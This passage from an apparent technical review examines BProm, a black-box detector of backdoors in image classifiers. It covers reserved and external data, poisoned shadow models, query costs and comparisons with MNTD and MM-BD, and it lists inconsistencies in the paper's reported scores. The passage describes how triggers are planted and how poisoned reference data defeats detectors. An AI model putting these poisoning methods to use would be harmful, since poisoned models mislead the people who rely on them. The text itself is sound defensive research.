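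More often, the tester knows the classes but has no pictures from the same source. A buyer of a traffic-sign classifier, for example, can photograph signs, but with a different camera and in different weather. Xu and colleagues tested this kind of shift on MNTD. For models trained on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, they trained the shadow models on digits from another collection, USPS. For CIFAR-10 models, they used ten hand-picked matching classes from Tiny ImageNet.

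The AUROC for the digit models hardly changed, going from 0.998 to 0.988 for patch triggers and from 1.000 to 0.996 for blended ones. For CIFAR-10 models it fell from 0.920 to 0.834 for patches and from 0.955 to 0.938 for blended triggers. Shifted data are therefore usable but can weaken detection. BProm might be affected less, because prompting puts all the models on the same new task, or more, because it learns from fewer shadow models. Huang and colleagues did not test this, since they always draw D_S from the official test set of the suspect model's task.

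### When the reserved data are poisoned

A tester might get D_S from whoever supplied the model. In the threat model of *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025), the attacker ships the backdoored model with a few clean samples for checking it. An attacker who can choose those samples could also put triggers in them.

*META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) shows that a small amount of contamination can damage a detector of this type. With 1,000 clean handwritten digits as reference data, MNTD had an AUROC of 0.999. With ten poisoned digits among the 1,000, its AUROC fell to 0.628. When the 1,000 digits were drawn at random from a training set with a poison rate of 5%, the AUROC was 0.473 for BadNets and 0.498 for Blended, no better than guessing, probably because the "clean" shadow models had also learned the backdoor. BProm trains its shadow models on its reserved data,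 D_S, in the same way, so it is probably vulnerable too, but Huang and colleagues do not report testing it with contaminated reserved data.

A small reserved set is attractive because it is more likely to be clean. If 0.3% of a training set is poisoned, as in most of BProm's CIFAR-10 attacks, the chance that 100 random pictures from it are all clean is 0.997^100, or 74%. For 1,000 pictures, it is only 5%. A hundred pictures are also quicker to inspect.

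Inspection helps against some attacks but not others. Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies and gave each of them 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, 10% of them poisoned. The inspectors missed about 11% of the poisoned pictures when the attacker had changed both the picture and the label, as in BadNets. When the attacker had changed the picture but kept the correct label, they missed more than 86%, which is close to guessing. They also rejected 9% of the clean pictures. If a reserved set of 1,000 contained ten poisoned pictures, about one would remain after inspection in the first case and eight or nine in the second.

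Zeng and colleagues' method, META-SIFT, automates the selection. Poisoned pictures follow a different pattern from clean ones, so it looks for a way to divide a dataset such that a model trained on one part makes large errors on the other. Against all 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, it picked 1,000 pictures, none of them poisoned. With pictures selected by META-SIFT, MNTD's AUROC returned to at least 0.995. But META-SIFT needs a large, mostly clean dataset to choose from, so it suits a tester who collects pictures from the internet but not one who has only a downloaded model and the hundred samples that came with it.

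Later methods have much the same limitation. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) also filters a clean subset out of poisoned training data. Defences that need clean data succeeded in 35 cases when the whole poisoned training set was available to filter, 50% more than when they had a clean sample of 5%. SAGE can use a much smaller verified sample, but it works best if the sample includes a few confirmed poisoned pictures, which a tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to have. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) argues that a defence should not rely on clean reference data, because the data has to be vetted by hand, but this advice is for people training a new model on suspicious data. BProm's tester has no access to the training data, so they have to find some clean pictures themselves.

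### Checklist for a reference dataset

For the reserved data:

- Reject pictures that came with the model or from its supplier, unless there is an independent reason to trust them.
- Reject the set if the model's classes are unknown or if any class has no pictures.
- Aim for about 100 pictures per class, in equal numbers. With as few as three per class, do not trust the default threshold.
- If the pictures come from a different source than the suspect model's training data, first check that the test can distinguish clean from backdoored models trained on the original kind of data.
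- Inspect every picture and label, but don't count on this to find poisoned pictures with correct labels.

For the external data:

- Reject a dataset with more classes than the suspect model.
- Reject it if clean shadow models with a prompt do little better than guessing, or if the task is so close to the original that they hardly need a prompt.
- List the classes it shares with the original task, and check which old label stands for which new one.
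- Keep at least 1,000 labelled pictures out of prompt training if prompted accuracy is part of the verdict.
- Choose from several suitable datasets at random, and do not announce the choice or the queries.

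## Adapting the suspect model and building models to compare it with

Once the tester has the reserved data D_S and the external data D_T, BProm takes eight steps. It uses M shadow models, of which n are clean. Typically, M is 20 and n is 10.

1. Train n clean shadow models on D_S, each from a different random starting point.
2. Make M − n copies of D_S. In each copy, pick a share p of the pictures, put a trigger on them and change their labels to a target class.
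3. Train one backdoored shadow model on each poisoned copy.
4. Freeze the shadow models and learn a visual prompt for each of them on the training part of D_T.
5. Draw q pictures at random from the test part of D_T.
6. Put each shadow model's prompt on these q pictures, send them to the model and join the q confidence vectors into one long row. Label the row "clean" or "backdoored".
7. Train the meta-classifier, a random forest, on the M labelled rows.
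8. Learn a prompt for the suspect model on the same training part of D_T, query it with the same q pictures in the same order, and pass the resulting row to the forest, which returns the verdict.

The tester doesn't use the suspect model until step 8, so they can do the first seven steps once when testing several suspect models for the same task.

### Poisoning the copies

The trigger in step 2 follows a formula that covers both patches and overlays:

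x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · ((1 − α) · t + α · x), with the new label y′ = y_t.

Here x is the original picture, t is the trigger pattern, and y_t is the target class. The mask m is 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere. A higher α makes the trigger fainter, so "transparency" is a better name for it than "intensity", the term Huang and colleagues use.

If α is 0, a white trigger with the value 255 changes a grey pixel from 100 to 255, as in a BadNets patch. If α is 0.8, the pixel becomes 0.2 × 255 + 0.8 × 100 = 131. A Blended attack mixes the trigger into the whole picture in this way, so its mask is 1 everywhere. The formula can't produce a WaNet trigger, which warps the picture. In their main experiment, Huang and colleagues trained the forest only on BadNets shadow models, so it had to detect every other attack without training examples.

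The tester can't copy a careful attacker's low poison rate. A rate of 0.3% is three pictures if D_S has 1,000, and less than one if it has 100. The shadow models will therefore usually be much more heavily poisoned than the suspect model.

It also makes sense to vary the target class. If every backdoored shadow model classified triggered pictures as "airplane", the forest might learn that high confidence in "airplane" means a backdoor, which wouldn't help detect a model whose target class is "truck". Ten backdoored shadow models are just enough to use each CIFAR-10 class as the target once.

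### What the meta-classifier works with

Suppose the tester trains 20 shadow models for CIFAR-10 and chooses q = 100. Each confidence vector has ten numbers, so the forest learns from a table of 20 rows and 1,000 columns. Column 438, for example, holds each model's confidence that the 44th picture belongs to the eighth class. For traffic-sign models with 43 classes, the table would have 4,300 columns.

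A random forest is a collection of decision trees. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about the columns, such as whether column 438 is above 0.3. It learns from a random resample of the rows, and its questions are selected from random subsets of the columns. The share of trees that vote "backdoored" is the model's score. Huang and colleagues used 10,000 trees in their main experiments and 50 for a visualisation. Extra trees make the vote steadier but add no information, because they all learn from the same 20 models.

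This table includes neither the prompted accuracy nor the correct labels of the q pictures. If two models each classify 40 of the 100 pictures correctly, one with a typical confidence of 90% and the other with 30%, a forest could easily tell them apart despite their equal accuracy. A verdict of "backdoored" therefore means that the suspect model's outputs resemble those of the backdoored shadow models, which may or may not be because it adapted badly. A tester who wants to know how well it adapted has to measure the prompted accuracy separately.

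### The size of the prompt

A border p pixels wide on a picture with height H, width W and C colour channels has

2Cp(H + W − 2p)

adjustable values. For a 30-pixel border on a 224 by 224 colour picture, this is 2 × 3 × 30 × (224 + 224 − 60) = 69,840.

There are two ways to apply such a border. Huang and colleagues describe shrinking the picture and placing the border around it. Bahng and colleagues enlarge the picture to the full input size and add the border's values to its outer pixels. Shrinking the picture reduces its resolution, while adding the values alters whatever is near the edge. Using the same method for every model probably matters more than which method is used.

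The width of 30 pixels comes from an experiment on satellite pictures with CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text. Bahng and colleagues compared borders with square patches of many sizes, placed either in a fixed position or at random. Borders and fixed patches worked better than randomly placed ones. Accuracy rose as the prompt grew to about 70,000 values, then fell, and altering even a single pixel improved accuracy by 3%. The experiment covered only one model and one dataset, so the best width for a small traffic-sign classifier could be quite different.

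A model that takes 32 by 32 pixel inputs, the size of a CIFAR-10 picture, has no room for a 30-pixel border. A 4-pixel border would leave 24 by 24 pixels for the picture and have 1,344 values. This smaller border can't adapt the model as much, but it is far easier to learn without access to the weights, as the query counts below show.

### Matching old labels to new ones

BProm leaves out the optional step that translates the model's old classes into new ones. If it matches classes by their position in the standard lists, a CIFAR-10 model classifying STL-10 images gets the following assignment.

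| Position | Model's output (CIFAR-10) | What it has to stand for (STL-10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | airplane | airplane |
| 2 | automobile | bird |
| 3 | bird | car |
| 4 | cat | cat |
| 5 | deer | deer |
| 6 | dog | dog |
| 7 | frog | horse |
| 8 | horse | monkey |
| 9 | ship | ship |
| 10 | truck | truck |

To correct the four mismatches, the prompt must swap the outputs for birds and cars, move horses out of the "horse" output, and move monkeys into it. Every picture gets the same border, so the border can do this only by interacting with the picture's contents.

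Bahng and colleagues measured how much a bad assignment can lower accuracy. They used a learned prompt to make an ImageNet model tell dogs from cats. Accuracy was 100% when "dog" stood for dogs and "cat" for cats, but it fell to 62.5% when they swapped the two, not far above the 50% that guessing would give.

In one of their BadBone experiments, Yang and colleagues reordered the STL-10 classes to match CIFAR-10. Nine of the ten classes then match, and the tenth pairs STL-10's monkeys with CIFAR-10's "frog". A model trained on CIFAR-10 would hardly need a prompt for this version of the task. Two testers using the same datasets could therefore run very different tests if they ordered the classes differently, so a report of prompted accuracy should always include the class order.

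For traffic-sign models, the first ten classes in the standard numbering are eight speed limits, the end of the 80 limit and "no overtaking". If classes are matched by position, the prompt has to make the model label airplanes as "speed limit 20" and birds as "speed limit 30". Most of these signs differ only in their digits, which may be one reason the traffic-sign models had such low prompted accuracy on STL-10. Ten signs with different shapes and colours might work better.

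Work on visual prompting has largely moved away from arbitrary assignments. Frequency mapping assigns each new class the old class that the model predicts most often for that new class's pictures. *Understanding and Improving Visual Prompting* (2022) shows that the best assignment can change as the prompt improves, so iterative mapping repeats the assignment during training. Tsao and colleagues' version repeats it at the start of every epoch (one pass through the training pictures).

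These methods still match each new class to a single old one. *Bayesian-guided Label Mapping for Visual Reprogramming* (2024) instead lets every old class count towards every new class, with weights estimated from the data. If a model predicts "dog" for many horses and some monkeys, a one-to-one mapping has to ignore one group, while a weighted mapping can use both. The paper includes a proof, limited to two old and two new classes, that weighted mappings are at least as accurate in expectation as one-to-one mappings.

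*You Only Reprogram Once* (Li, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods on 12 tasks, using a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. The paper's own method, YORO, derives a linear mapping without training a prompt. It sends each training picture through the model once, computes the average output for each new class and how outputs vary within classes, and calculates the mapping from these figures. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Flowers102 is a collection of flower photographs in 102 classes.

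| Mapping | Average of 12 tasks | CIFAR-10 | Flowers102 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random one-to-one | 27.2 | 63.0 | 11.0 | 73.5 |
| Frequency | 37.2 | 65.7 | 20.0 | 73.1 |
| Iterative | 40.6 | 65.5 | 27.9 | 75.2 |
| Bayesian | 45.3 | 66.7 | 44.4 | 74.5 |
| Linear, learned with the prompt | 56.3 | 72.1 | 76.7 | 82.1 |
| YORO, no prompt training | 68.6 | 86.2 | 88.0 | 72.3 |

The average with the linear mapping is more than twice the average with the random one, although the frozen model is the same. The gains would probably be smaller in BProm's experiments, because a CIFAR-10 model has only ten outputs to combine, while an ImageNet model has 1,000. Training a prompt can still be worthwhile, since YORO did worse on SVHN than most of the older methods.

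Learning a separate mapping for each model could mislead BProm's forest, which compares models column by column. If one model used "frog" for horses and another used "deer", the two prompts would push the same pictures towards different outputs, and the forest might pick up this difference instead of a backdoor. A tester who learns mappings should at least translate the confidences into the new classes before giving them to the forest.

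A simpler solution is to choose one sensible mapping in advance and use it for every model. Tsao and colleagues describe a way to automate the choice by turning class names into vectors with CLIP's text encoder and matching each new class to the old class whose name has the most similar vector. Two new classes can be matched to the same old class, so someone has to check the result. For CIFAR-10 and STL-10, this method would match each of the nine shared classes to itself and make the task too easy, so it suits less closely related datasets.

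### Learning a prompt with and without gradients

The tester owns the shadow models, so they can learn the prompts for these models by gradient descent. The gradient measures how the error would change if each of a prompt's 69,840 values rose slightly. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, computes the whole gradient in one forward and one backward pass through the network. The tester then moves every value a little in the direction that lowers the error and repeats with the next batch of pictures. Bahng and colleagues did this for 1,000 epochs.

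Backpropagation needs the weights, which the tester doesn't have for the suspect model. The tester can use the confidences to compute the error for any given prompt, but not the gradient. Estimating the gradient by changing one value at a time would take 69,841 queries for a single picture.

A cheaper method changes all the values at once in random directions. With r random directions u₁, …, u_r, each of length 1, the estimate is

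gradient ≈ (d / r) · Σ [(L(θ + μu_i) − L(θ)) / μ] · u_i,

where L is the error, θ the prompt, d the number of values in it and μ a small step. This takes only r + 1 queries per picture, but the estimate is very noisy if d is large. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is roughly √(r/d), where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. With 45 directions and 69,840 values, it is about 0.025. With the 1,344 values of the smaller border, it is about 0.18.

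Huang and colleagues suggest a different gradient-free method, CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). It draws candidate prompts at random around a current best guess, measures the error of each, and moves the guess towards the better ones. It also tracks which changes tend to work well together and spreads the next candidates further along those directions.

This record is a matrix with an entry for every pair of values. For 69,840 values it has about 2.4 billion distinct entries, compared with 0.9 million for 1,344 values. Simplified versions of CMA-ES store much less, but they can't learn which values to change together. Alternatively, the search can adjust a few hundred numbers and compute the whole border from them.

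The number of queries is also a problem. A common rule for the size of the group gives 37 candidates for 69,840 values. If the tester measures each candidate on 128 pictures, one round takes 4,736 queries, so 100,000 queries allow only 21 rounds. Huang and colleagues do not report how many queries their search needed or how large their prompt was, so it is hard to judge what the test would cost on a paid service.

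### Query budgets

The literature on misusing models gives some idea of how many queries adaptation takes. In *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022) used the random-direction method to make ImageNet models classify medical pictures. For retina pictures, they report that AlexNet, an older image classifier, reached 77.5% accuracy with 45 directions and 110,400 queries, and 79.3% with 55 directions and 134,400 queries.

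These counts are probably too low. The figure of 110,400 is exactly 2,400 × 46, where 2,400 is the number of pictures in their test set, and all their other query counts fit the same pattern. But their algorithm estimates a gradient for each of 3,000 training pictures in each of ten epochs, which would take 3,000 × 46 × 10 queries, or about 1.4 million.

Other published query counts are much higher. In *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) adapted CLIP to ten datasets with two gradient-free methods, BAR and BlackVIP. BAR needed 613 million queries and BlackVIP 754 million. These totals, about 60 to 75 million per dataset, include the queries made when using the adapted model. At a hypothetical price of a tenth of a cent per query, 60 million queries would cost $60,000, 110,400 would cost $110, and the q = 100 queries that produce the verdict would cost $0.10.

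More queries don't guarantee a good prompt either. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, CLIP's average accuracy was 57.2% without a visual prompt and 74.4% with one learned from gradients. Prompts learned from queries reached 61.4% with BAR and 62.9% with BlackVIP, at most a third of the gain from gradients. Zheng and colleagues found much smaller gaps between gradient-based and query-based training, from 0.3 to 5.8 percentage points, and the gaps tended to be largest when there were few training pictures.

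BProm learns the shadow models' prompts from gradients but finds the suspect model's prompt through a search, and this difference could make a clean suspect model look worse than it is. The tester can avoid this by learning the shadow models' prompts with the same search and the same query limit. That takes more computing but no paid queries, since the shadow models run on the tester's own machine.

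The shadow models can also reduce the number of queries needed. Zheng and colleagues first learned a prompt on one ImageNet model with gradients, then refined it on another through queries. For AlexNet, this gave an accuracy of 80.0% with 14,400 queries by their count, compared with 77.5% from 110,400 queries without the first step. BProm's tester could similarly start the search from a shadow model's prompt. This might work less well, because shadow models trained on a few hundred pictures resemble the suspect model less than two full ImageNet models do each other.

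Zhang and colleagues avoid most of the queries by training a local model to imitate the service and then learning the prompt on that model. This cut the total for ten datasets to about 20,000 queries and gave a higher average accuracy than BAR or BlackVIP. The method is good for getting a useful classifier but doubtful for finding a backdoor, because the local model learns only from the service's answers to clean pictures and may not reproduce whatever the backdoor changed in the original.

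A tester should also ask the provider for permission. Learning a prompt means sending thousands of nearly identical pictures. Zheng and colleagues showed that a detector other researchers built to catch attacks on single pictures also catches this pattern. The detector compares each query with the user's earlier ones and raises an alarm if the 50 most similar are too close to it. During the search with 110,400 queries, it raised 1,810 alarms, any of which could get an account blocked.

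### How many shadow models

Huang and colleagues varied the number of shadow models, keeping half of them clean and half backdoored. The table gives the AUROC for two attacks and the training time for ResNet18 on a single RTX 4090 graphics card, with CIFAR-10 as the original task.

| Shadow models | CIFAR-10, Blended | CIFAR-10, Adap-Blend | Traffic signs, Blended | Traffic signs, Adap-Blend | Hours |
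|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.938 | 0.789 | 0.967 | not reported |
| 10 | 0.874 | 0.985 | 0.854 | 0.989 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 4.8 |
| 40 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 9.5 |

Each shadow model takes about 14 minutes, so the total time grows in proportion to the number of shadow models. MobileNetV2, a smaller network, takes about half as long (1.2, 2.4 and 5.2 hours). These times cover the shadow models and the meta-classifier, and the search for the suspect model's prompt presumably takes additional time.

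A short calculation suggests why 20 models could be enough and ten too few. A column of pure noise can separate the clean rows from the backdoored ones perfectly by luck, and a forest would then treat it as a useful feature. With ten rows of each kind, there are 184,756 possible sets of ten rows that could have the highest values, and two of those sets give a perfect separation. Among 1,000 noise columns, we would therefore expect about 0.01 to separate the rows perfectly. With five rows of each kind, there are only 252 possible sets, so about eight columns would do so, and with one row of each kind, all 1,000 would.

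However, the AUROC for Adap-Blend on CIFAR-10 was already 0.938 with only two shadow models, so luck cannot explain the whole table. Many of the columns must contain a real difference between these clean and backdoored models.

### How MNTD differs

MNTD, the older detector from *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, also passes the joined outputs of shadow models to a meta-classifier, but it uses no prompt and no second task. It makes up for this with more varied shadow models and specially designed queries.

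Xu and colleagues train their detector with jumbo learning, which draws a new attack at random for every backdoored shadow model. The mask, pattern, transparency and target class all vary, and the poison rate ranges from 5% to 50%. They still got good results when they cut the number of shadow models from 4,096 to 256, half of them backdoored. Huang and colleagues argue that BProm needs only one type of attack because all attacks distort the feature space in the same way.

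MNTD's queries start as random noise. Gradient descent then adjusts them together with the meta-classifier until the outputs of clean and backdoored shadow models differ as much as possible. The tester needs gradients only from the shadow models, so the suspect model can stay a black box. Ten queries to the suspect model are enough, whereas BProm may need hundreds of thousands.

Xu and colleagues also tried training the meta-classifier on clean shadow models alone, so that it would flag anything unusual. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC fell from 0.920 to 0.640 for patches and from 0.955 to 0.738 for blended triggers. Including backdoored shadow models in the training set therefore seems to improve detection, even if their attacks differ from the one the attacker used.

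Huang and colleagues write that BProm does better than MNTD with far fewer shadow models. On CIFAR-10, they give BProm an AUROC of 1.0 for both BadNets and Blended, and MNTD 0.92 and 0.955. The MNTD figures match those in the original MNTD paper by Xu and colleagues, who tested the detector on small networks with an accuracy of about 61%. Huang and colleagues tested BProm on ResNet18 models with an accuracy of about 93%, and the attacks had different settings. A fair comparison would run both detectors on the same models.

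MNTD and BProm also differ in when they need the most computing time. On handwritten digits, MNTD's shadow models took about 12 seconds each to train and the whole preparation took about 14 hours, but checking a model afterwards took under 3 milliseconds. BProm needs less than 5 hours to prepare 20 ResNet18 shadow models, which are much larger networks, but then has to learn a new prompt for every suspect model. BProm's small number of shadow models is an advantage for a buyer with one model to check, but a model marketplace that checks thousands of classifiers for the same task would probably need less computing time with MNTD.

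## What the published experiments found

Huang and colleagues evaluated BProm on groups of 60 suspect models, 30 clean and 30 backdoored by the same attack. In the main experiment, all suspect and shadow models were ResNet18s, the new task was STL-10, and the reserved data were 10% of the test set for the suspect model's task. All the backdoored shadow models had BadNets backdoors.

Huang and colleagues ran the attacks with the default settings of Backdoor Toolbox, a public collection of attack code. The attacks were BadNets, Blended, WaNet, Adap-Blend, Trojan (a pattern computed to activate chosen units in a network), BPP (a trigger that reduces the number of colours), Dynamic (a trigger that differs from picture to picture) and Adap-Patch (small patches, with correct labels on some of the triggered training pictures). On CIFAR-10, the poison rate was 5% for WaNet and 0.3% for the six other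 attacks whose rates Huang and colleagues list. The backdoors worked at least 98% of the time and lowered accuracy on clean pictures by at most 2.4 percentage points.

Sixty models are enough to show a large effect but not to measure a low error rate. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of clean models has about a 21% chance of flagging none in a sample of 30.

### Scores on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs

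BProm's average AUROC over the eight attacks was 1.000 on CIFAR-10 and 0.983 on traffic signs. The only scores below 1.000 were for WaNet and BPP on traffic signs, both 0.933. The table compares these averages with those of seven of the ten other detectors in the experiment.

| Detector | What it judges | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Incoming pictures | 0.694 | 0.733 |
| TED | Incoming pictures | 0.543 | 0.718 |
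| Frequency | Pictures, without using the model | 0.963 | 0.950 |
| Activation clustering | Training pictures | 0.863 | 0.524 |
| Confusion training | Training pictures | 0.840 | 0.844 |
| SCAn | Training pictures | 0.822 | 0.829 |
| MM-BD | Models | 0.838 | 0.667 |
| BProm | Models | 1.000 | 0.983 |

Most of these detectors separate triggered pictures from clean ones, so their AUROCs are presumably computed over pictures, while BProm's is computed over models. They also need different access. Popovic and colleagues point out that methods such as activation clustering assume that the tester has the whole training set. The table therefore doesn't show that BProm is better than Frequency, for example, because the two detect different things.

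The exception is MM-BD, which searches for the input that gives each class the largest possible lead over the others and flags the model if one class's lead is unusually large. In *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tuned MM-BD's threshold for each dataset and network design, then ran it on 1,350 backdoored models and 232 clean ones. It detected only 35.1% of the backdoored models and flagged 19.4% of the clean ones. Stricter scoring may partly explain the low detection rate, since Yu and colleagues appear to count a detection only if the detector also identifies the right target class. Still, MM-BD did much better in Huang and colleagues' experiment than in this larger one, so BProm's scores could also depend on the choice of models and attacks.

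The comparison also probably contains a copying error between the BPP and WaNet columns. For eight of the ten other detectors, the scores for the two attacks are identical to three decimal places on both datasets. BPP reduces colours and WaNet warps the picture, so 16 exact matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence. SCAn's results suggest that the WaNet column is the wrong one. Its AUROC for WaNet on CIFAR-10 is 0.498, no better than guessing, but Huang and colleagues report an F1 of 0.935 against the same attack in their appendix. If the WaNet column is wrong, the averages for several of the older detectors are too low. Leaving out one of the two columns would only raise BProm's average on traffic signs from 0.983 to 0.990.

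### Other networks and larger datasets

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other network designs. With MobileNetV2, BProm's average AUROC was 1.000 on both datasets. With MobileViT, which combines convolution with the attention mechanism used in language models, it was 0.995 on CIFAR-10 and 0.990 on traffic signs.

BProm's results were weaker with the Swin Transformer, a design built mainly on attention. Its AUROC was still 1.000 for BadNets, Blended, Trojan and WaNet, but lower for the other three attacks.

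| Attack on Swin Transformer | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | 0.800 | 1.000 |
| Adap-Blend | 0.895 | 0.800 |
| Adap-Patch | 0.867 | 0.933 |
| Average of all seven attacks | 0.937 | 0.962 |

The attacks in the table either vary the trigger or leave the correct labels on some triggered pictures, which makes them less like the BadNets attacks in the shadow models. That might explain the lower scores, but WaNet is also quite unlike BadNets, and BProm detected it perfectly. WaNet's much higher poison rate may have helped. The other detectors in this experiment did worse on average, with a best score of 0.889 on CIFAR-10 and 0.853 on traffic signs.

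In all these experiments, the tester presumably knew which design to use for the shadow models, but a buyer with black-box access may not. Huang and colleagues therefore used ResNet18 shadow models to judge MobileNetV2 suspects, and they report an AUROC and F1 of 1.000 for all three attacks they tried.

*ArcGen* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested two meta-classifiers, MNTD and Universal Litmus Patterns, on traffic-sign models with BadNets backdoors. Their AUROCs were between 0.92 and 0.98 on a simple architecture they had been trained on, but between 0.47 and 0.54 on MobileNetV2, which they had not been trained on. The architectures gave such different outputs for the same queries that the meta-classifiers could no longer find the backdoors.

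BProm may avoid this problem because it first adapts every model to the same task, which could make the outputs of different architectures more alike. However, three attacks and one pair of convolutional networks are not much evidence for this. A harder test would use ResNet18 shadow models to detect backdoors in Swin Transformers.

Huang and colleagues also used two larger datasets, for which their text and tables disagree. For Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the text gives an average AUROC of 0.899 with ResNet18 and 0.912 with MobileNetV2. The table gives 0.979 and 0.992, which agree with its scores for the individual attacks. Both figures in the text are exactly 0.080 lower, so they may come from an earlier draft.

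For ImageNet the difference is reversed, with an average of 0.9996 in the text and 0.9570 in the table. The table's scores are 1.0000 for BadNets and Trojan, 0.9986 for Adap-Blend and 0.8296 for Adap-Patch, which do average 0.9570. Without Adap-Patch the average would be 0.9995, so the text may have left out the attack that BProm detected least well. Either way, the text alone makes BProm look almost perfect on ImageNet, although Adap-Patch often evaded it.

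The ImageNet scores are also hard to reconcile with the amount of reserved data. ImageNet has 50,000 validation pictures in 1,000 classes. If the reserved data were 10% of these, the shadow models learned each class from about five pictures and were very unlikely to be good classifiers. Near-perfect detection with such poor shadow models is possible, but it would be remarkable, and Huang and colleagues don't discuss it.

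### The version with a single shadow model

None of these scores measures how well low prompted accuracy alone indicates a backdoor, because the forest does not take that accuracy as an input. The closest measure is the F1 score of the version with a single shadow model and no reserved data, which was 0.8137 on CIFAR-10 and 0.7499 on traffic signs.

A forest can't learn to separate clean from backdoored models if it has an example of only one kind, so this version presumably compares the suspect model directly with the one reference model, for example on how well each adapts to the new task. Without reserved data, the reference model must have learned from pictures outside the suspect model's task, so the two could adapt differently for reasons unrelated to a backdoor.

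If the experiment again used 30 clean and 30 backdoored models, the simple version's F1 score of 0.75 on traffic signs means it gave between 12 and 20 wrong verdicts on the 60 models. The total would be 12 if every error was a missed backdoor and 20 if every error was a false positive. On CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives about 9 to 14 wrong verdicts. Labelling every model "backdoored" would give 30, and the full detector gave none on either dataset.

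The simple comparison is somewhat informative, but most of BProm's success must come from what the full version adds, including more shadow models, examples of real backdoors, data from the suspect model's own task and the complete confidence vectors. Huang and colleagues don't add these one at a time, so we can't tell which matters most. They report the simple version only for BadNets. A buyer who learns a prompt and rejects the model because its accuracy is low is using a method much closer to the simple version than to the detector with an AUROC of 1.000.

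### The conflict over poison rates

The paper's results conflict most seriously on how detection depends on the poison rate. The table below combines CIFAR-10 AUROCs from three of Huang and colleagues' experiments. The 0.3% row comes from the main experiment, the other BadNets figures from a test of low poison rates, and the other Blended and Adap-Blend figures from the experiment that also measured prompted accuracy.

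| Poison rate | BadNets | Blended | Adap-Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.000 | | |
| 0.3% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.5%, 1% and 2% | 1.000 | | |
| 5% | 1.000 | 0.607 | 0.607 |
| 10% | 1.000 | 0.933 | 0.909 |
| 20% | | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Taken alone, the figures from 5% to 20% fit the theory well, because the AUROC rises as prompted accuracy falls.

Huang and colleagues report an AUROC of 1.000 at a poison rate of 0.3%, though by that reasoning detection should be even harder at this rate, with an AUROC close to 0.5. The attack's success rate can't explain the difference, since it was above 99% at both 0.3% and 5%.

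Yu and colleagues found a more ordinary pattern with their own detector, HTell, which caught more backdoored models as the poison rate rose. They planted patch backdoors in three sizes of ResNet and tested 48 backdoored models at each poison rate. HTell caught 43 at 1%, 46 at 5% and 48 at 10%. Another detector, MM-BD, did worse at the higher rate with ResNet18, catching five of 16 models at 1% and only one of 16 at 10%. Detection therefore doesn't always improve with the poison rate, but a drop from perfect to almost useless, followed by a full recovery, still needs an explanation.

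The experiments may have used different versions of the same attack. For example, BadNets succeeded 100% of the time at a poison rate of 0.3% in the main experiment. In the test of low poison rates, it succeeded 70.9% of the time at 0.2% and 83.8% at 0.5%, so a rate of 0.3% should have given a figure between those two. Huang and colleagues say they followed the set-up of Guo and colleagues in the low-rate test, which could explain the gap. The Blended models may also have had a fainter trigger or different training in one of the experiments.

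Something other than the backdoor may have separated the two groups in the main experiment. For instance, if the clean models had a different training schedule from the backdoored ones, and the clean and backdoored shadow models differed in the same way, the forest could have learned to recognise the schedule. There is no direct evidence that this happened. An easy check would be to train 30 more clean models using the code for the backdoored ones with the poison rate set to zero, then see whether BProm labels them clean.

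The third possibility is simply a mistake in one of the tables.

If the AUROC of 0.607 is correct, BProm can miss a strong and quite common type of backdoor. If only the main results are correct, BProm works at low poison rates, but the drops in accuracy at much higher rates don't explain why.

### Problems with the AUROCs

Some of the reported AUROCs seem to come from the detector's verdicts rather than its scores. A verdict is either "clean" or "backdoored", so many pairs of models tie, and each tie counts as one half. The AUROC then becomes

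AUROC from verdicts = ½ × (share of backdoored models caught + share of clean models passed).

In one run with SVHN as the external data, Huang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.933 and an F1 of 0.937. Catching all 30 backdoored models and wrongly flagging four of the 30 clean ones would produce both figures, since ½ × (1 + 26/30) = 0.933 and 60/64 = 0.9375. MM-BD's AUROC scores are all multiples of 1/30, which would be odd if they came from ranking all 900 pairs of backdoored and clean models.

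Huang and colleagues don't compute AUROC the same way throughout. For traffic signs with little reserved data, they report an AUROC of 1.000 and an F1 of 0.782, which can't both come from the same verdicts. Readers therefore can't tell which kind of AUROC they are looking at. If every AUROC came from verdicts, the choice of method would matter little, and a score of 1.000 would even be stronger evidence, because it would mean that the detector made no errors at its actual threshold.

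The WaNet result on traffic signs is inconsistent under either method. The AUROC is 0.933 in the main table, but the F1 is 1.000 in the appendix, apparently for the same experiment. An F1 of 1.000 means the detector made no errors, so its AUROC must also be 1.000.

Some figures for the other detectors look wrong too. On ImageNet, STRIP has an AUROC of 0.05 for two attacks. If that were true, reversing its scores would give an AUROC of 0.95. The intended figure was probably 0.5, which would raise STRIP's average from 0.294 to 0.519. On CIFAR-100, activation clustering has an AUROC of 0.000 for four attacks, so reversing its scores would give a perfect AUROC of 1. Those figures are more likely F1 scores, where zero means the detector caught nothing.

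BProm would still have the highest average in both tables after these corrections, but its lead would be smaller. The number of such errors is a reason not to rely on small differences anywhere in the paper.

### Independent evidence

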